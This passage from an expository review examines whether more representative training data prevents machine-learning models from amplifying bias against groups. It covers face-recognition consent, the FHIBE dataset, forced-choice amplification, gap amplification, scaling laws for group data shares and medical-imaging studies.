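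The intended use was fairly harmless. Dark-skinned owners would have benefited from a phone that recognised them and kept strangers out. The alleged deception would still be wrong, even with signed forms. Raji and colleagues give an example in which both the collection and the likely uses are troubling. A startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, partly through surveillance cameras, without seeking their active consent.

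### The cost of being left out

One reply to these critics is that many of the systems are already in use and their errors are harming people. Police have arrested people after false matches. The undated post *In every reported case where police mistakenly arrested someone using facial recognition* states that all the people wrongly arrested in cases known at the time were Black. The post covers only cases that became public, so it is weak evidence of how often such arrests happen, and later cases may have changed the pattern. Still, anyone who opposes improving the software has to explain what should protect the people it misidentifies.

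Hassein's answer is to ban face recognition, which would prevent both false matches and accurate surveillance. This is realistic in some places. Raji and colleagues list San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville among the American cities already restricting or banning the technology by early 2020. Where a ban is unlikely, the choice is harder, since refusing to improve the software leaves people exposed to its mistakes. Campaigners who base their case for a ban on those mistakes, rather than on an objection to surveillance itself, also risk losing the argument once the software improves.

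In medicine, refusing inclusion usually directly harms the people left out, as the chest X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues showed. A patient gains nothing from being hard to diagnose. Patients can still object to how a hospital obtains or shares their records, but that is a reason to change the terms of collection. Leaving them out of the data would not improve their care.

### A dataset built on consent and pay

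Sony AI tried to show that researchers can collect diverse pictures of people fairly. In November 2025 it released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has more than 10,000 images. The pictures show almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who received detailed information about the project and its risks before consenting, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. Sony AI also paid them. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) explains that the dataset is for testing how a model's performance varies with the person, the camera and conditions such as lighting.

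FHIBE addresses much of the criticism of how IBM and Google's contractor got their pictures, but it is small. It has about a hundredth as many images as Diversity in Faces, and an average of about 25 people per country or region, too few for a reliable result in most of them. It took three years to make, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Sony AI built it to evaluate models, so it can help a developer find a gap but not close it. Closing the gap would take other data, and collecting that data from the web without consent would repeat the original problem.

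The participants' consent also covers only their own pictures. They can't consent for people whom a company or police force later scans with a model that did well on the test.

### When accuracy serves the person

The main disagreement is therefore about whether a particular system should exist, which no dataset can settle. Williams argues in *Fitting the description* that researchers and policymakers should ask that question before considering how to develop a system responsibly. The answer can differ between uses of the same technology. Considering what happens to the person when the system is right, as well as when it is wrong, helps to answer it.

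| Use | If the system is right | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a skin disease | The patient can get suitable treatment | The patient may get the wrong treatment or none |
| Unlocking your own phone | You get in | You can't get in, or a stranger can |
| Checking a driver's identity before work | The driver can start work | The driver loses income |
| Identifying people at a protest | Police know who attended | Police may suspect someone who wasn't there |

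Better data gives the patient and the phone's owner a benefit they want, so the case for representation is strong if developers collect the data fairly. But the protester may find a correct result as unwelcome as a mistake. Better data would protect bystanders from false matches, but it would also make the surveillance more effective.

Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts after face recognition failed. More pictures of trans people in the training data might have let those drivers work, but a different way of checking their identity would have too. The case is mixed, because a correct result only lets drivers do what they could have done without the check.

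## Why and when models exceed the bias in their data

Whether better data can stop a model from amplifying bias depends on why the model amplifies it. Researchers have identified several causes, mostly in experiments with artificial groups, and more than one can operate in the same model. They have made more progress in measuring amplification than in explaining it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that AI researchers usually study finished models and rarely ask how a behaviour developed during training. They say fairness research is especially far behind.

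### Forced choices on weak evidence

The gender-only rule in the painting example doubled the gap in the data because it had to choose one answer for each picture based only on gender. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated what the best possible classifier does when it also has some other evidence.

Their formula covers a choice between two labels. Let p be the base rate of the more common label. The evidence about each case is a score that follows a bell curve for each label. The two curves have the same spread, and D is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If D is 0, the evidence is useless, and if D is 4, the curves hardly overlap. The best classifier predicts the more common label too often by

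B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that p is 75% and D is one half. Then β is −2.20, and the two values of Φ are 0.026 and 0.007. The last two terms of the formula add up to 0.25 × 0.026 + 0.75 × 0.007 = 0.012, so the classifier predicts the rarer label in 1.2% of cases. It predicts the more common label in 98.8% of cases, about 24 percentage points more often than that label occurs. This happens because the classifier chooses the rarer label only when the evidence favours it by more than three to one, which is rare when the evidence is this weak.

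The formula describes labels, but it applies to each group separately if the classifier can tell the groups apart. In the painting example, 75% of the women and 25% of the men were painting. If gender is obvious and the other evidence is this weak, the best classifier will predict painting for 98.8% of women and 1.2% of men. Resetting one threshold to match the overall rate removed most of the amplification in Wang and Russakovsky's test, but it wouldn't help here because the classifier's predictions already match the overall rate of 50%.

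A developer can bring the predictions back to each group's base rate, but only by giving up accuracy. These are the results for the women in the example.

| How the classifier chooses | Predicted to be painting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The more probable label | 98.8% | 75.1% |
| A threshold that matches the base rate | 75% | 68.8% |
| At random, in proportion to each label's probability | 75% | 64.2% |

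The new threshold changes some women's predictions to "not painting" even though painting is still more probable for them, so it causes more errors than it prevents. Choosing labels at random causes even more errors, because chance then decides even the clear cases. A classifier could also report its probabilities without choosing a label. These probabilities would average 75% for women, as in the data, but someone might still have to choose later.

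Leino and colleagues checked the formula on four real datasets that roughly fitted its assumptions. On a diabetes dataset, a simple classifier predicted the more common label 8 percentage points too often, and the formula gives 9. On a drug-use dataset, the excess was 12 points, and the formula gives about 16. None of these tests compared groups of people.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured gender bias amplification on imSitu, the collection of activity pictures in which Zhao and colleagues had found it. Their model gives every possible answer a probability. Average amplification was 9.7 points when they counted only the most probable answer for each picture, and 3.2 points when they used the probabilities themselves. The first figure is more than twice what Zhao and colleagues had measured.

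Forced choices therefore explain about two-thirds of the amplification in this model. The probabilities were also too extreme. Jia and colleagues noticed that they became more extreme as the model overfitted its training pictures. They suspected that overfitting was one of the main causes, but didn't test this.

Representative data would not remove the effect of forced choices. If an association is accurate, a perfectly representative sample will contain it, and the best classifier will exaggerate it whenever other evidence is weak. Better evidence would help more than representative data. Raising D, the strength of that evidence, from one half to 2 would reduce the share of women for whom the classifier predicts painting from 98.8% to 79%.

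In the closest experiment with real people, Wang and Russakovsky hid the person in each picture, and amplification from objects to gender grew, as the formula predicts. Researchers could test the opposite direction by blurring the activity, leaving the person visible and checking whether amplification grows by the predicted amount.

### Many weak clues and too little data

According to the formula, the best classifier has no bias towards either label when both are equally common. Leino and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the usual way can still be biased in this case.

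Suppose a model recognises cooking by one strong clue, a pan in someone's hand, and hundreds of weak ones, such as the colour of the walls. With few training pictures, it tends to give each weak clue slightly too much weight. These errors largely cancel out if half of the weak clues point towards cooking and half point away from it, but if most point towards cooking, the errors add up and the model predicts cooking too often.

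To test this, the researchers created data with two equally common labels, one strong clue for each label and 1,000 weak clues that all pointed to the same label. The trained model predicted that label about 24 percentage points too often. In related simulations with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the bias shrank as the data grew. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps using a few examples at a time, consistently produced the bias, while some other training methods produced little.

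The best classifier for such data has no bias, so removing the bias need not reduce accuracy. Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the most influence in favour of each label. In an image model that predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive, this cut the excess predictions from 7.7 points to 0.2 and slightly raised accuracy. On a small prostate dataset, it cut the excess from 47 points to 10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. On a colon dataset, however, it hardly changed the bias.

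The amount of data matters more for this problem than its make-up, so a larger sample with the same proportions should reduce the bias, while changing the proportions of a small sample may not.

The study measured how often models predicted each label, so it doesn't show that weak clues amplify associations with groups. Weak clues could do this if many of them were linked to a group, as clothes and hairstyles are to gender. Researchers could test this by finding the weak clues linked to gender in a set of photographs, removing them and measuring whether the amplification falls.

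### Signals that are easy to learn

A model can also rely on group membership because it is easier to recognise than the label. Hall and colleagues studied this with artificial groups, which let them control how strongly group and label were associated. They took CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and randomly assigned half the categories to "yes" and half to "no". They created the groups by inverting some pictures, as in a photographic negative. In one experiment they inverted 20% of the "yes" pictures and 80% of the "no" pictures.

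Inverted and ordinary pictures were therefore two groups of equal size that the model could easily tell apart. A picture's group had nothing to do with what the picture showed, but it was a good predictor of the label.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The model soon got most of the typical pictures (ordinary "yes" pictures and inverted "no" pictures) right. Its accuracy on the others started very low and rose slowly as it learned to recognise the objects. As it rose, amplification fell, then increased slightly near the end of training.

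The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict whether a picture was inverted, and the object determined the group. The label was now easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the model's predictions were less biased than the data. In another experiment, they blended two photographs, one determining the label and the other the group. The model weakened the association between label and group when the group photograph was faint, and amplified it when that photograph was clearly the more visible.

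Small models amplified bias the most, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy signal. Amplification fell as models grew, then rose again. Hall and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn both signals and uses the group to make its predictions more confident.

Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small, had a similar effect. Amplification was lowest at a moderate penalty, which was stronger than the penalty that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore end up with more amplification than necessary.

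Above a certain training set size, more data reduced amplification. Models trained on very small sets also amplified less, probably because they failed to learn even the association between inversion and the label.

Equal group sizes did not prevent amplification in these experiments. Amplification disappeared when the labels were equally common in both groups, but Bell and Sagun point out that this follows from the definition, since a model can't amplify an association that its data lacks. A representative sample of a population with such an association would still contain it. Developers can instead train for longer, collect more data or choose the model's size and penalty with amplification in mind. But to measure amplification while tuning, they need to know each example's group.

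Real groups are rarely as easy to tell apart as a picture and its negative. To test whether the result holds for them, researchers could use photographs of people doing many different activities, measure how easily a model recognises each activity and the person's gender, and check whether amplification is strongest where gender is easier to recognise than the activity.

A study by Stock and Cissé, which Leino and colleagues describe, suggests how an easy signal might work in pictures of real people. The study examined models trained on ImageNet, where about equal numbers of basketball pictures showed Black people and white people. But of the pictures that a model classified as basketball, 78% showed Black people and 44% showed white people (some showed both). White people appeared in 90% of the basketball pictures that it misclassified.

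A possible explanation is that Black people were rare in the rest of the collection, so their presence predicted basketball. If so, balancing the basketball pictures could not have solved the problem. The developers would have needed more pictures of Black people doing other things.

### One model for several groups

The mechanisms so far exaggerate which label a model predicts. Gap amplification concerns errors instead. Bell and Sagun measure it with a factor, k:

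k = gap in the joint model / gap between the separate models

In the example at the start, joint training widened the gap from 5 points to 9, so k is 9/5, or 1.8. The factor k can be below 1 even when joint training makes both groups worse off. If it had instead raised the error rates from 5% to 12% for group A and from 10% to 15% for group B, the gap would have narrowed to 3 points and k would be 0.6.

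In a controlled test, Bell and Sagun built two groups of pictures from CIFAR-100. In the easy group, the model had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They joined the two tasks into one, with equal numbers from each group and no association between group and label. The joint model eventually classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, however, it did worse on the hard group than a model trained only on that group, and its accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups was wider than the gap between models trained separately on each.

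They repeated this with 30 combinations of tasks. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, had an average k of 1.19, with a margin of 0.12. LeNet, an older and much simpler network, had a k of 0.84. But the simpler models were inaccurate overall, and Bell and Sagun suspect the models learned too little to do well even on the easy groups.

They attribute the amplification to training, which finds simple patterns first and favours whichever group the model can handle with them. Amplification peaked early in training, so stopping early made it worse. Widening the network brought k close to 1, and penalising how sharply the output changes with the input brought it below 1.

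Checking the data in advance would not have revealed the hard group. The pairs of categories that were hard to separate varied between models, and the distance between the average pictures of two categories barely predicted how well a model could separate them.

Bell and Sagun also tested real groups. Besides the age-estimation model described at the start, they trained a model to recognise objects in Dollar Street photographs, using equal numbers from four household income levels. The gaps between the poorest quarter and the others were wider than when each income level had its own model. This test was less well controlled because the mix of objects differed between income levels and the model used features learned from ImageNet, which may already have favoured richer homes.

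Subramonian and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of the same effect. They analyse a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, with a penalty on large weights, and vary its size to imitate small and large neural networks. In their setup, two groups can differ in how much their features vary, how the features relate to the number being predicted, and how noisy the labels are. The theory predicts gap amplification even when the groups are the same size, and simulations closely matched its predictions.

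For example, suppose a model multiplies one measurement by a weight to predict an outcome. The correct weight is 1 for group A and 4 for group B. The measurement averages zero in both groups, but its variance is 2 in A and 1 in B. A separate model for each group can predict perfectly. With equal numbers from each group, the joint model that minimises average squared error uses a weight of (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 3 = 2. Its average squared error is 2 × (2 − 1)² = 2 for A and 1 × (2 − 4)² = 4 for B. The weight is closer to A's because A's measurements vary more, so the same error in the weight adds more squared error there.

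In this case, a developer could close the gap by drawing about 59% of the data from B. Both groups would then have an error of about 3.1, which is better for B and worse for A. A model with a separate weight for each group would have no error for either.

Training on several groups together can also narrow the performance gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that they had randomly coloured red or green. They mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but a model trained on both did about equally well on each colour. It could learn the shapes from the more reliably labelled red digits and apply them to the green ones.

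Equal shares of the training data don't guarantee equal performance, and a group that is difficult for a model may need more than an equal share. When Bell and Sagun added about 60% more photographs of people marked as Black to their age-estimation data, the performance gaps between that group and every other group narrowed. Counting the group's existing photographs twice as often also helped, but less.

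The evidence from real people is still limited. It comes from one type of network, tested on faces that annotators had sorted by race, and from the less controlled income test. A stronger study would repeat the comparison between joint and separate training with several kinds of model, on tasks such as diagnosis, and with people who had identified their own group.

### Models large enough to memorise

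Large models can also fail small groups in another way. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs that Hooker and colleagues also used. They gave extra weight to rare combinations of hair colour and gender, such as blond men, so that every combination counted equally in training. They measured the error rate for the combination each network classified least accurately.

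For the smallest network, that rate was 25.6%. For networks large enough to label every training picture correctly, it was over 60%, although their average accuracy was better. These large networks did worst on blond men, the rarest combination.

The researchers think these networks had memorised the exceptions. Suppose gender gives the wrong hair colour for 20 of 1,000 training pictures, and the hair is too unclear to judge in 100. A large network can rely on gender and memorise 20 exceptions, or rely on hair and memorise 100. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the network will rely on gender, which fails on new pictures of blond men. Extra weight doesn't prevent this, because once a network gets every training picture right, there are no errors left to weight. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simple linear model.

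The argument suggests discarding data as a remedy. If the developer keeps the 20 exceptions and only 20 of the other pictures, a model that relies on gender must still memorise 20 exceptions, but one that relies on hair must now memorise only about 4. Sagawa and colleagues cut the CelebA training set to equal numbers of pictures for each combination of gender and hair colour, leaving 3.4% of the pictures. A large network trained on these pictures had an error rate of 15.1% on the combination where it did worst, and its average error was about the same as that of the small network trained on the full set.

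Changing the make-up of the data can therefore fix this problem, but a proportional sample wouldn't, because blond men would remain rare in it however large it was.

These studies don't show that either large or small models are fairer in general. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the rare groups when 90% of the examples fitted the association, but better when the groups were balanced. Similarly, Bell and Sagun found that wider networks reduced gap amplification in balanced data. But the theory of Subramonian and colleagues predicts that large models can widen gaps in balanced data too, especially when the number of features is close to the number of examples.

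Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that many biases of language models appear to be increasing with each new generation. This doesn't show that size is responsible, because new generations also differ in their data and training methods. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data about people, with and without balanced groups. They would need to measure both error gaps and bias amplification, since Sagawa and colleagues measured only errors.

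### Groups with too few examples

Training a model to minimize average error gives rare groups little weight, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is why their automated scorer widened the gap between English learners and other students. A model trained mostly on top-scoring answers by fluent writers may treat fluency as a sign of scientific knowledge, and would then give too many top scores to fluent students and too few to English learners.

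They express amplification as the sum of those two errors:

BiasAmp = (FP₁ − FP₂) + (FN₂ − FN₁)

Group 1 is the other students, and group 2 is the English learners. FP is the share of a group's answers that wrongly get the top score, and FN is the share that deserve the top score but don't get it. The formula shows which errors widen the gap, but it doesn't show that scarcity causes those errors.

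To test remedies, Wang and colleagues used five questions with about 200,000 answers each. They trained their scorer on 1% of the available training answers, about 1,400 per question, to imitate a typical small test. They then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners, obtained in four ways: real answers from the unused data, copies of answers already in the training set, a language model's paraphrases of those answers, and answers generated by their own method, BRIDGE. In BRIDGE, a language model rewrote the scientific content of other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners, and a filter removed unconvincing results.

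The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

On average, real answers reduced amplification by about a quarter and BRIDGE reduced it by more than 40%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Copies made hardly any difference on average, even though they also make top scores more common among the English learners in the training set. The benefit of real answers therefore probably came mainly from their content, as the argument about scarcity predicts.

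But the results often varied between training runs by more than the differences in the table. Real answers made little difference on question 5, and nothing helped on question 4. Twenty answers may have been too few.

Some of the amplification could also arise because the scorer must choose a single score for each answer. English learners earned the top score less often than other students, so when the scorer is unsure about an answer, it is less likely to give the top score if the writing looks like an English learner's. More data in the same proportions would help if there were too few examples from English learners, but it would not fix this problem.

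Wang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations with data they already had. They used the other 99% of the training answers only as a source of real answers to add, so their results don't show what happens when a scorer learns from about 140,000 answers in the same proportions. Scarcity would be the likely cause if amplification disappeared at that size, but if it remained, a larger representative sample would not be enough to prevent it.

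### Settings chosen after training

The amount of bias can change even when the data and the trained model stay the same. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Users can choose the number of steps and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) tested how these settings affect bias.

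One experiment used a generator trained on handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to their digit. With few steps, the generator paired digits with their assigned colours less often than the training data did, and with many steps it did so more often. Stronger guidance also increased bias, including in a generator trained on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men.

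They also asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, which suggests that using fewer steps could reduce the bias with little loss of quality. The researchers had no comparable figure for lawyers in the training data, so this result shows that the settings change the bias but doesn't show whether the generator amplified it.

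Representative training data would change the bias that a generator starts from, but the settings could still raise or lower that bias. Anyone measuring amplification in a generator should therefore report the settings, just as they would report a classifier's decision threshold. A useful next experiment would repeat Seshadri and colleagues' comparison, which used training captions as prompts, at several settings and for many occupations. It could show how much of the small amplification they found came from the model and how much from the settings.

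## Whether more data from a group improves results for that group

When a model makes more mistakes on one group than on others, the usual advice of collecting more data from that group helps only if a shortage of examples caused the mistakes. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts, and more data of the same kind reduces only one of them.

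### Three parts of a group's error

Suppose a developer trains the same type of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The models will disagree about some cases because they learned from different examples. Statisticians call the resulting errors variance. If most of the models agree on an answer that a better rule would avoid, the type of model doesn't suit the problem. Statisticians call these errors bias, but they have nothing to do with prejudice, so "misfit" is a clearer name. The remaining errors are noise, which even the best possible rule would make with the recorded information. For example, if two patients have identical records but different diseases, no rule can diagnose both correctly.

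The performance gap between groups A and B combines the differences in all three:

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Suppose a model gets 8% of group A and 16% of group B wrong. The 8-point gap can come from variance, misfit or noise. If variance accounts for 7 of the points, enough data from B could nearly close the gap. If misfit accounts for them, the developer needs a more flexible model. If noise does, the developer has to record something new, such as a blood test, because noise can't be reduced while the measurements stay the same.

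To estimate how much additional data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a curve of the form a·n^(−b) + d to each group's error, where n is the number of examples. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the fitted error approaches d.

The researchers found that a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews clearly had too few reviews of books by women. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were about books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding reviews in the same proportions reduced both errors but left a gap. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

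More data had a mixed effect on a model that used census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, the difference between how often the model missed high-earning women and high-earning men fell by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that with even more data, this difference would level off at about 4 percentage points, while the difference in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, roughly where it already was.

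In a third case, the model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only about 3% of the total and white patients made up 71%. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories.

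These forecasts are rough, because noise is hard to estimate. For men in the census data, three standard methods give upper limits of 4%, 19% and 29% for the noise. A learning curve is better for predicting the effect of doubling a dataset than the effect of unlimited data.

### A scaling law with two sample sizes

A group can also benefit from other people's data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore use both the number of examples from the group, n_g, and the total number, n:

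error of group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

- σ_g² n_g^(−p) is the part that only the group's own examples reduce.
- τ_g² n^(−q) is the part that falls as the whole dataset grows, whoever the examples come from.
- δ_g is the floor that remains however much data the developer collects.

The exponents p and q determine how quickly the errors fall. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data can't help, so τ_g is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, σ_g is zero. Most cases lie in between. For example, wages might rise with experience at the same rate in two regions but start from different levels. Data from both regions helps estimate the rate, but only a region's own data helps estimate its starting level.

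With the law, a developer can work out how to divide a fixed number of examples between groups. If γ_g is a group's share of the population, the lowest overall error comes from giving it this share of the sample:

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

The sum runs over all groups h. The second and third terms of the law drop out because they don't depend on how the developer divides the sample.

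In the simplest case, p is 1 and σ is the same for every group, so the error that depends on a group's own data is inversely proportional to its sample size. Each group's best share of the training data is then proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so the best shares are 75% and 25%.

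The table shows this for a sample of 1,000, assuming that a group's own-data error is 10 divided by its number of examples.

| Majority and minority examples | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 1.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 750 and 250 | 1.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 and 500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Proportional and equal shares give the same overall error, and the sample between them gives a lower one. In the proportional sample, replacing one majority example with a minority example lowers the minority's contribution to overall error about nine times as much as it raises the majority's. So even a developer who cares only about overall error should collect more than a proportional share from the minority.

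The 25% figure depends on p. If p is 0.5, the minority's best share is 19%, and if p is 0.1, it is 12%. Rolf and colleagues estimated values of p from about 0.02 to 0.54 in the real datasets they studied. The best share also depends on how hard each group is to learn. If p is 1 but σ² is nine times as large for the majority, the best sample is 90% majority and 10% minority, the same as their shares of the population.

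### Collecting data and reweighting it

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets: pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions grouped by the patient's age, book reviews grouped by genre, online course records grouped by education, and incomes grouped by sex. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied each group's share from 0% to 100%.

Overall error changed little across the middle of the range, but in the two image datasets it rose sharply when one group became rare, as when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin pictures. Each group's error changed much more than the overall error, so a developer could often improve results for one group with almost no increase in overall error.

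Data from other groups helped in some cases more than others. Errors on animals and vehicles depended almost entirely on each group's own pictures. Younger skin patients seemed to benefit from older patients' pictures, but not the other way round. For reviews, courses and incomes, the size of the whole dataset mattered more.

Extra data can also make results worse. One source of skin images, a study called SONIC, contained only benign lesions. Leaving out its 7,401 images raised the model's score on the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is random guessing.

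A developer who can't collect more data can reweight the existing examples. Importance weighting multiplies each example's error by γ_g/α_g, the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 1% of the sample, each of its examples counts ten times. This corrects the group's influence on training but adds no information, and one unusual example can distort the model ten times as much. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) instead trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group has the highest error.

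Both methods helped most when a group had a very small share of the training set. Their advantage shrank as the sample approached the best mix of groups, and reweighting a poor sample improved accuracy less than starting with a good one. Importance weighting barely improved the course and income models, and it made the book review model worse. The science scorer in the BRIDGE study likewise gained little from copies of existing answers.

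### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Every group that Rolf and colleagues studied got at least somewhat better results with a larger share of the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found many groups that did not. They used four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 sets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%.

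They split each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as by sex, age or how the image was taken. The table shows how much accuracy on a group changed as its share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from a straight line fitted to the results and is averaged over the two groups. In these runs, fine-tuning could change the whole model.

| Task | Groups | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
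|---|---|---|
| Finding fluid around the lungs | White and non-white patients | −0.3 |
| Finding fluid around the lungs | Women and men | 0.4 |
| Finding fluid around the lungs | Front and side X-rays | 3.4 |
| Recognising malignant skin lesions | Women and men | 5.8 |
| Recognising malignant skin lesions | Sources of the pictures | 12.9 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Before and after 2017 | 1.3 |
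| Recognising toxic comments | Mention of sexual orientation or none | 9.4 |

When the researchers split the data at random, accuracy changed by one point or less. The share of women therefore made almost no difference in the X-ray task but a clear difference in the skin task. A developer can't assume that a group needs more data just because it did in another application.

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why a group benefits from a larger share of the training data: it was rare in the earlier data, the model started out doing badly on it, or one of its labels was much more common than the other. None of these predicted the results in all the real datasets, although the second and third were strong predictors for online comments.

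### Distance inside the model

Their own explanation depends on how a neural network represents an input. The network first converts the input into a list of numbers called the internal representation, which has 1,024 numbers in the X-ray model. The network's last layer then turns this list into a yes or a no.

Each list can be pictured as a point in space. If the points for women with fluid around their lungs lie among those for men with the condition, and the points for women without it lie among those for men without it, a boundary learned from men will also work for women. If the women's points lie elsewhere, the model needs examples of women to place the boundary correctly. Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis is that the further apart two groups lie in a pre-trained model's representation, the more their results depend on their shares of the fine-tuning data.

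They measure separation by total variation distance. Among patients with the same label, this is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in any one region of the space. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap.

The researchers proved a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Take two models that differ only in the group shares of their fine-tuning data. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for any group g

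|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

where Acc(g) is a model's accuracy on the group and Acc is its accuracy on everyone, each averaged over the two labels. The reason is that a model's accuracy on either group must lie within ε of its accuracy on everyone. Comparing two models doubles that margin. For example, if ε is 0.03 and the two models' overall accuracies are 85% and 86%, their accuracies on women can differ by at most 7 points.

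The proof assumes that both models share a fixed representation, so fine-tuning changes only the last layer, and that the researchers test both models on the same population. It shows that close groups can't be very sensitive to their shares of the training data, but not that distant groups will be.

The distances the researchers measured are also not quite the ε in the proof. They calculated the distance for each number in the list separately and took the average. This can understate the distance, because two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine. Small samples, on the other hand, overstate the distance. In the skin data, even groups divided at random measured more than 0.25 apart.

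The clearest support comes from a test in which the model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Red and green digits lay close together in the model's representation, and each colour's share of the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. Low and high digits lay about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share fell. The colour groups and the digit groups were the same size and had the same base rate of odd digits, so neither size nor base rate could explain the difference.

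In the real datasets, more distant groups also tended to be more sensitive. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them in a single round. Each correlation is based on only a few divisions of the data.

To test whether the distance between groups causes sensitivity to their share of the training data, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty for keeping groups apart. The distance fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share fell from one percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may have become less sensitive because it learned less, so the result only suggests that distance causes sensitivity.

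### Lungs and kidneys

Two earlier studies of medical images had found that a group's share of the training data can't explain every gap in results. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, much as Larrazabal and colleagues had done. Weng's team used one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred.

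The share of each sex in the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it was not the only cause of the gaps. If it had been, the models would have done better on whichever sex was in the majority, and in most cases this pattern did not appear. For collapsed lungs, the models did better on men in one collection even when trained only on women, and better on women in the other collection whatever the mix.

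Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue makes women's lungs harder to see. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps for collapsed lungs appeared only when the test images came from one particular collection, regardless of which collection the model had trained on. The gap therefore seems to come partly from the test data, and more training images can't remove that part.

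Faulty labels are one possibility, and treatment is another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in the same two collections, models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients who had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. If men and women in a test set differ in how often they have drains, a model that relies on drains will appear to work better for one sex.

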